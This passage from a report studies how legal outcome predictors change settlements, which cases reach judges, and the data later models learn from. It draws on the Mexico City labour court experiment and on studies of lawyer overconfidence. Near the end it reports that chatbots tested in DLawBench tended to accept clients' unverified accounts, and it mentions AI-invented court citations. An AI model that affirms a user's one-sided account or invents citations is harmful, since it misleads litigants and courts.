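Some evidence suggests that lawyers' own forecasts can have this effect. In interviews and other research from 2014 and 2015, before predictors were in wide use, Alexander and two colleagues found that employment lawyers thought discrimination claims were hard to win and had moved towards claims for unpaid wages. Even people with good discrimination claims had trouble finding a lawyer. A predictor trained on the resulting cases could entrench the pattern, but the research shows that the problem can arise without one. Alexander knew of no study of how predictors affect lawyers' choice of clients.

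Stiglitz applies the argument to settlement as well as filing. Courts can revise the law only if people litigate claims that would probably lose under the current rule. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) ended legal segregation in public schools, but even Thurgood Marshall, who led the case for the families, had doubted that a majority of the justices was ready to overrule the precedent that allowed it. A model trained on the Court's earlier decisions would probably have predicted that the families would lose.

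The example supports both sides, because the families sued despite the doubts. Stiglitz accepts this and argues that heavy reliance on forecasts would slow the law's development, not stop it. Most of the loss might be in minor cases, where a court distinguishes an old decision from a new situation without anyone outside the field noticing. A good predictor could also help repeat players such as insurers identify the claims that threaten a rule they like.

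Settlement may also deprive the law of written reasons. Stiglitz cites a 2020 study by Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler, which found that state courts were deciding fewer disputes over online consumer contracts and so had less chance to develop the law on them. Models would also have fewer opinions to learn from, so their forecasts might get worse. Parties would then misjudge more cases, and more disputes would go to court and produce new opinions. This would limit the damage, but Stiglitz sees no guarantee that the process would end at a healthy level.

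#### Replies

The main reply is that people can't follow rules they can't predict. If the van company can find out cheaply that courts hold drivers liable for doing 35 past a school, it can tell its drivers to slow down and prevent some accidents. Stiglitz counts this compliance as a benefit, along with quicker settlements and more time for judges to spend on difficult cases. In an ordinary speeding case, these benefits seem to me to outweigh the loss of another opinion that repeats a settled rule. The argument is weaker when the rule is in doubt, because a forecast then helps people comply with a rule that a court might have abandoned.

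Predictors might also bring more unusual cases to court. Alexander suggests that lawyers could fill most of their time with safe cases and use the income to take risks on claims like Emily's. Predictors could also discover neglected kinds of claim. Gregg Shavitz, a Florida injury lawyer, learned by accident that some clients had not received their overtime pay, and built one of the country's busiest wage practices. A model that searched for such claims could make these discoveries depend less on luck. Some lawyers also choose cases to change the law and expect to lose often, so a low forecast is less likely to deter them.

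Alexander also proposes some safeguards. Developers could give extra weight in training to novel arguments that succeeded, law firms could refuse to turn anyone away because of a score alone, and government agencies could bring the kinds of cases private lawyers avoid. However, the extra weight would make forecasts for new claims too optimistic, and lawyers who lost money on those claims might stop trusting the model.

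Stiglitz points out that courts control much of the data that models need. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., names the judges who will hear a case about two months before the argument, partly to encourage settlement. Three other federal appeals courts name them only on the morning of the argument, which makes forecasting harder. Courts could also leave opinions unsigned or dissents unpublished, as the Court of Justice of the European Union always has, so that models learn less about each judge. Stiglitz suggests that courts adjust these practices to allow some prediction, but not perfect prediction.

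Timing is the easiest of these to change because judges could keep writing and voting as they do now. Unsigned opinions would make individual judges' views harder to identify, for the public as well as for models. All these measures reduce the accuracy of forecasts for cases already in court. But when a client like Emily first consults a lawyer, nobody knows which judges would hear her case, and her low score would come mostly from the lack of earlier cases like hers.

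## What happens when parties are given predictions

A forecast can change how a dispute ends only if it differs from what the parties already believe. Lawyers and their clients make their own forecasts, and evidence suggests these are usually too optimistic.

### Forecasting without a model

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* points out that everyone in a lawsuit acts on some forecast. That includes insurers, who set money aside for claims, and litigation funders, who pay for other people's lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings. In a study published in 2010, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and three colleagues asked 481 American lawyers with a case set for trial to name the minimum result they wanted and say how confident they were of getting it. The lawyers were overconfident on average, and 44% got less than their minimum. Experienced lawyers were no better calibrated than new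 ones, and asking lawyers to list reasons why they might fail didn't help.

Lawyers may learn little from experience because they face a selective labels problem too. A lawyer who settles a case never finds out how the court would have decided it.

Randall Kiser, Martin Asher and Blakeley McShane (2008) studied 2,054 California cases in which the parties had failed to settle. In 61% of them the plaintiff ended up with no more than the defendant had offered, and in 24% the defendant did worse than if it had accepted the plaintiff's demand. These mistakes cost plaintiffs about $43,000 on average and defendants about $1.1 million.

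Not all of these refusals were bad decisions. Suppose our injured driver has a 40% chance of winning $90,000 and a trial would cost her $5,000. The trial is worth $31,000 to her on average, so she is right to refuse an offer of $25,000, even though there is a 60% chance that she will lose and wish she had taken it.

Optimism also appears when both sides have identical information. In an experiment that George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1993, 160 students read the same file about a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000. Students playing the plaintiff predicted that a judge would award $38,953 on average, while those playing the defendant predicted $24,426. In a follow-up published in 1995, 28% of pairs failed to settle when the students knew which side they were on before they read the file, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. People apparently read the evidence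 in their own favour, so a forecast from someone who isn't on either side might help the two sides settle.

### Forecasts in Mexico City's labour court

Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, worked with the Mexico City Labor Court to test this on real lawsuits. The court received more than 35,000 new cases a year and finished fewer than 30,000. Nearly all came from workers who said an employer had dismissed them without severance pay. The law gives such workers at least 90 days' wages, and Mexico has no unemployment insurance. In *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from the Oxford research centre CSAE, Sadka recalls that the court's president sought her out, partly because so few cases were settling. About 55% settled, although most claims were small and legally simple.

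Both sides were very optimistic. In the first group of cases, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, and the employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%. In Priest and Klein's terms, Pp was 79% and Pd was 32%. With a gap of 47 points, a dispute goes to trial unless settling would save the two sides almost half the award. The researchers' model put the workers' chance at 41%, so most of the error was on the workers' side. Only 27% of the workers knew how many days' pay they were legally entitled to.

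#### How the forecasts were made

The researchers' model, which they called the calculator, estimated how likely a case was to end in each possible way, how much the worker would collect and how long the case would take. It based these estimates on details in the worker's first filing, such as wage, hours, time in the job, industry and type of lawyer. Its main version used 5,005 lawsuits filed in 2011 and finished by December 2015.

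The training cases were a selected sample. Almost 30% of the lawsuits filed in 2011 were still open at the end of 2015, and the researchers expected most of those to end in a ruling or lapse. Only about 9% of the training cases ended in a ruling. In the experiment, 33% of the cases whose parties got no forecast had ended in a ruling about 42 months later, partly because the experiment included only lawsuits that had reached a hearing. The researchers warned the parties about the problem, but argued that the forecast settlement amounts were sound because cases that settle nearly always do so within two years.

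#### Who received them

In the spring of 2016 the researchers chose cases at random from lawsuits at any stage. From October 2016 to February 2017 they worked with first hearings and chose days at random. An assistant gave everyone present a printed sheet, spent about five minutes explaining it, and pointed out that a court conciliator could help them negotiate. In 2017 and 2018 they also gave forecasts to dismissed workers who had come to the court for information and had not yet sued.

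At first hearings, workers and employers received different sheets. Both sheets showed the expected settlement. The workers' sheet also showed how often similar workers who didn't settle collected nothing, while the employers' sheet showed the average sum collected by workers who won. Each side therefore saw the figure most likely to make it fear a ruling, so the results from these hearings may overstate the effect of a neutral forecast.

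The table shows the settlement rates. The last column adds the estimated effect of the forecast to the rate without one.

| Cases | Counted | Settled without a forecast | Settled with a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits at any stage | Same day | 6% | 11% |
| First hearings | Same day | 16% | 20% |
| Both groups, worker at the hearing | Same day | 23% | 38% |
| Both groups, worker at the hearing | About 42 months later | 50% | 58% |
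| Dismissed workers who had not sued | Within two months | 39% | 45% |

Taken alone, the gain at first hearings could be due to chance, but it is close in size to the gain in the first group. The journal version, Sadka et al. (2024), reports that the forecasts nearly doubled settlement rates and shortened cases.

#### When only the lawyer was told

Workers attended 18% of the hearings, while their lawyers were almost always there. When only the lawyer was present to receive the forecast, the settlement rate rose by less than two percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If lawyers had passed the forecast on to their clients, settlements would have caught up later, but they did not.

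The researchers' explanation is that lawyers and clients want different things. Private lawyers at this court typically charge about $100 to file a case and take 30% of what the worker recovers. Suppose an employer offers 20,000 pesos now, and a ruling in three years has a 30% chance of yielding 100,000. A worker with no wages may well prefer a certain 14,000 after fees to a 30% chance of 70,000. A lawyer with 30 such cases can wait, and will earn more on average by refusing all the offers. The forecasts had an effect only where the worker had a private lawyer, which fits this explanation, though very few workers in the experiment had a public one.

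The result held when the researchers adjusted for the possibility that workers who came to the hearing were more willing to settle. They used hearing times for this, because the court assigned them at random and workers attended the earliest and latest slots more often. The researchers also tried a leaflet that advertised the conciliators without giving a forecast, and it had no effect.

In Gans's model, when a party withholds a forecast, the other side can infer the forecast from that silence. This requires the other side to know that a forecast exists, and a worker who had stayed at home didn't know there was one.

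#### How far the forecasts moved beliefs and prices

Before seeing the forecast, the workers who had not yet sued estimated their chance of winning at 89% on average. Afterward, the average fell by only 6 points. About 30% of them changed their estimate, and they must have lowered it by about 20 points on average. This may be enough to explain the result, since the settlement rate also rose by only 6 points, but most workers remained far more optimistic than the court's record justifies.

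Few people settled for the predicted sum. Of the settlements reached after a forecast, 29% were within 25% of the calculator's figure, compared with 24% of the other settlements. If settlements moved strongly towards forecasts, a calculator retrained on them would be partly learning from its own output, but the five-point difference suggests that this effect was small here.

Sadka and colleagues also found that workers who received the forecast in person recovered more on a measure that gives more weight to small sums, though the average recovery in pesos didn't change measurably. Among workers who had not sued, those with a forecast were about 7 percentage points less likely to say they had run short of money for food or stopped paying for basic services.

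#### What was left for the judges

The researchers checked how the lawsuits had ended about three and a half years later.

| Ending | Without a forecast | With a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Ruling for the worker | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Ruling against the worker | 26.9% | 19.6% |
| Dropped or lapsed | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Still open | 11.9% | 13.1% |

Taken at face value, the table shows that forecasts changed which cases reached a ruling. Without a forecast, 33% of lawsuits ended in a ruling. With one, 25% did, and nearly all of the drop was in rulings against workers. Workers won 19% of the rulings in cases without a forecast and 23% in cases with one, although the law and the judges were the same. This resembles the made-up van disputes, in which forecasts led the parties to settle the clear cases and the plaintiff win rate rose.

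However, the table compares groups with different mixes of cases. First hearings made up about 71% of the cases with a forecast and 51% of those without, and lawsuits at that stage settle more often. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the settlement rate after 42 months was about 9 percentage points higher with a forecast if the worker had attended the hearing and 2 points lower if not. Since workers attended fewer than one hearing in five, these two differences roughly cancel out across the whole sample. The 9-point difference could also be due to chance, because one that large would appear about 16% of the time if forecasts had no lasting effect. The evidence that forecasts produced settlements on the day is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they changed which cases judges eventually decided.

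The effect may matter more now. The court proposed that Mexican labour law provide for personalised statistics and for conciliation before a lawsuit, and the Senate passed both ideas in 2019. If calculators like this were widely used, anyone retraining one would be using many cases that earlier forecasts had influenced.

In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, a talk at the University of Hong Kong, Niblett (2025) described an empirical study of how settlements change when parties bargain with an algorithm in mind. The published summary gives no results, but it points to the effect of judges using predictions themselves, which the Mexican experiment left out. If the parties expect a judge to follow the algorithm, its forecast becomes the likely ruling, and they have a strong reason to settle at that figure whatever they think of the merits.

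### A laboratory test of an algorithm that closes the gap

Some online services go beyond forecasts and propose a settlement. *Online Dispute Resolution* (Hakimov et al., 2026) describes an experiment on such services, registered in June 2026, with 3,200 online participants. Two people had to divide 100 points, worth two pence each. If they failed to agree, each received a private fallback amount drawn at random between 0 and 100, representing what a party would expect from going to court.

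In the basic version, each person submits a request. If the two requests add up to 100 or less, the platform splits the surplus equally, and both sides can accept or reject the proposed split. Otherwise it recommends no deal. Another version lets people revise their requests once. In the algorithmic version, the platform uses a regression on earlier players' requests to estimate each side's fallback amount and proposes a compromise based on those estimates.

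Suppose two people ask for 60 and 50 of 100 points. The requests total 110, so the basic version ends without a deal. Now suppose the algorithm estimates that people who ask for 60 usually have a fallback of 45, and people who ask for 50 usually have a fallback of 30. That leaves 25 points to share. The algorithm splits them equally and recommends 57.5 and 42.5. If the estimates are right, both people do better than their fallbacks.

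People may change their requests once an algorithm uses them. Someone who expects the platform to discount a request of 60 might ask for 75, and a rule trained on requests made without an algorithm would then misjudge the fallback. The researchers planned to retrain the algorithm on requests made under the algorithm itself, to avoid what they called the "selected labels problem". On 8 July they dropped the plan because requests with and without the algorithm did not differ significantly, so retraining would have produced almost the same rule. They replaced the planned retraining with a more aggressive version of the algorithm that discounts requests 1.5 times as much.

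This experiment is one of the few to test directly whether a model's predictions change its own training data, and here they apparently didn't. The sample was large enough to detect fairly small changes. But participants played only four rounds for pennies, and the instructions did not give them the formula, so they had little chance to learn how to exploit it. Insurers who handle thousands of claims would have far more opportunity to learn.

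An older experiment found the opposite reaction. Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, had people bargain for 40 rounds through an automated system that settled a dispute whenever the two bids came within a set range. The rule encouraged people to take aggressive positions. The difference in results may come from the extra rounds or from the rule, which made exaggeration less risky.

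### Who uses predictions now

Stevenson and Wagoner wrote in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Big Data* (2015) that lawyers had begun to rely on patterns in legal data instead of intuition. When Alexander surveyed the market several years later, the three big American legal research companies, LexisNexis, Westlaw and Bloomberg Law, all sold litigation analytics. Much of this was descriptive, such as a count of a judge's past cases in some field, so lawyers had to make the forecast themselves. But Lex Machina, which LexisNexis owns, estimated how likely a judge was to grant certain motions, and CourtQuant in Britain offered probabilities of both outcome and settlement. Blue J, which Niblett co-founded, predicted Canadian tax rulings.

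Outsiders can't easily tell how good these products are. Alexander notes that access is expensive and that companies often don't reveal the inputs or the algorithms. An independent tester would have to record a product's forecasts while cases were still pending and check them after the cases ended.

Organisations with private records of settlements are best placed to avoid selection bias. Morgan & Morgan, a very large American injury firm, uses data on both past settlements and court proceedings to decide how to handle a case. *Conflict Analytics* argues that models need both kinds of data. *Predicting negotiation behavior to support decision making in civil dispute resolution* predicts an opponent's next offer from past negotiations and illustrates this with an example from the official British portal for low-value injury claims. A lawyer who has only public judgments can't build either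 kind of model.

Insurers have used software to value injury claims for decades. The best-known program, Colossus, suggests a settlement range after an adjuster enters the injuries and treatment. In 2010 Allstate, one of the largest American insurers, agreed to pay $10 million to end an examination of its use of Colossus by regulators from 45 states. The regulators found that Allstate had been inconsistent across its regions in tuning the program, which means adjusting its values to match past claims. If those claims were settled with the program's help, an insurer's low offers can lower the program's later valuations, even if no court ever agrees that such injuries are worth little. Court records would not reveal this loop, since the claims never reach them.

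Litigation funders and insurers against legal costs also invest in prediction, according to Alexander. Funders may affect selection more than other users because they decide which lawsuits get the money to continue. If a funder refused every claim with a low score, more of those claims would settle for little or never be filed.

People with little money have mostly had simpler tools. A legal aid group in Philadelphia uses a program that checks whether someone can clear a criminal record and prepares the paperwork, and a clinic at Duquesne University built one that checks whether a parent has grounds to appeal a child support order. Both programs apply fixed rules and do not predict outcomes. Alexander attributes this to the low profit in eviction and benefits cases and the difficulty of obtaining state court data.

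In the Mexican study, both sides received free forecasts, unlike in the market. If only the van company's insurer has a good forecast, it becomes the better-informed side, as in Bebchuk's model, and plaintiffs will win fewer of the cases that still go to trial. One-sided forecasts could therefore increase the bias from private information even while leading more disputes to settle.

### Who sues

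The employment lawyers who moved from discrimination claims to wage claims made that choice before prediction tools were in wide use, so it doesn't show how much the tools have added. Alexander worries that a tenant fighting eviction could be turned away because an old conviction lowers the predicted chance of success, though a creative lawyer might see strengths in the case that the model missed.

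General chatbots may have a larger effect because people can use them without a lawyer. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with citations invented by AI, and many of the people who filed those citations were representing themselves. The database doesn't show whether they would have sued without a chatbot.

The dismissed workers in Mexico City provide the closest experimental evidence because they saw a forecast before they had hired anyone. More of them settled without suing. But their forecast came from a calculator based on thousands of finished cases, whereas a chatbot has only one party's account of one case. The models tested in *DLawBench* tended to accept a client's unverified account. Someone who already believes that she has an 89% chance of winning could become even more confident, which would widen the gap between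 the parties' expectations.

Chatbots also make a complaint cheaper to write, which could increase the number of lawsuits even if nobody's forecast changed. Suppose preparing a small claim used to cost $600 in time and fees and now costs $100. A $2,000 claim used to be worth filing only if the chance of winning was above 30%, and now the chance only has to be above 5%. Courts would receive more weak claims, as they did in the recessions that Siegelman and Donohue studied, and the win rate would probably fall. An outcome predictor trained on older cases would then overestimate plaintiffs' chances in new ones. A first step would be to count the lawsuits filed by people without lawyers before and after chatbots became common, but this would not show whether an increase came from cheaper drafting or more confident plaintiffs.

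### Legal limits on prediction

France has gone furthest in restricting predictions about judges. Article 33 of its justice reform law of March 2019 bans anyone from reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The law doesn't ban forecasting a case from its facts or comparing whole courts.

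The ban could make forecasts slightly less accurate, but it may do more harm to research. The best methods for correcting selective labels in bail cases compare strict and lenient judges, and a French study that identified judges to do this would risk breaking the law.

European Union law also gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, as Alexander notes. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law. Neither rule would normally stop a lawyer or an insurer from consulting a forecast before making a settlement offer, the use most likely to change which cases reach judgment.

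### The links nobody has measured

Researchers have measured how forecasts affect settlement in a randomised experiment with real lawsuits, and they have some evidence on how forecasts affect beliefs. Nobody has yet measured whether the settlements that forecasts produce make later models worse, or whether repeated retraining would bring a legal predictor to a performatively stable point. The laboratory trial came close, but the researchers cancelled the planned retraining.

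A court could extend the Mexican design to measure whether giving parties forecasts changes what models learn from rulings. It would give forecasts in a random half of its cases, wait for the cases to end, train one model on the rulings from each half, and test both models on the same new disputes. The existing experiment produced only about 490 rulings, which is too few for this. If the workers' true win rates in the two halves differed by four percentage points, as in the raw figures, the court would need about 1,600 rulings in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rates at which lawsuits in Mexico City reached a ruling, that would take 11,000 or 12,000 lawsuits, about a third of what the court there used to receive in a year.
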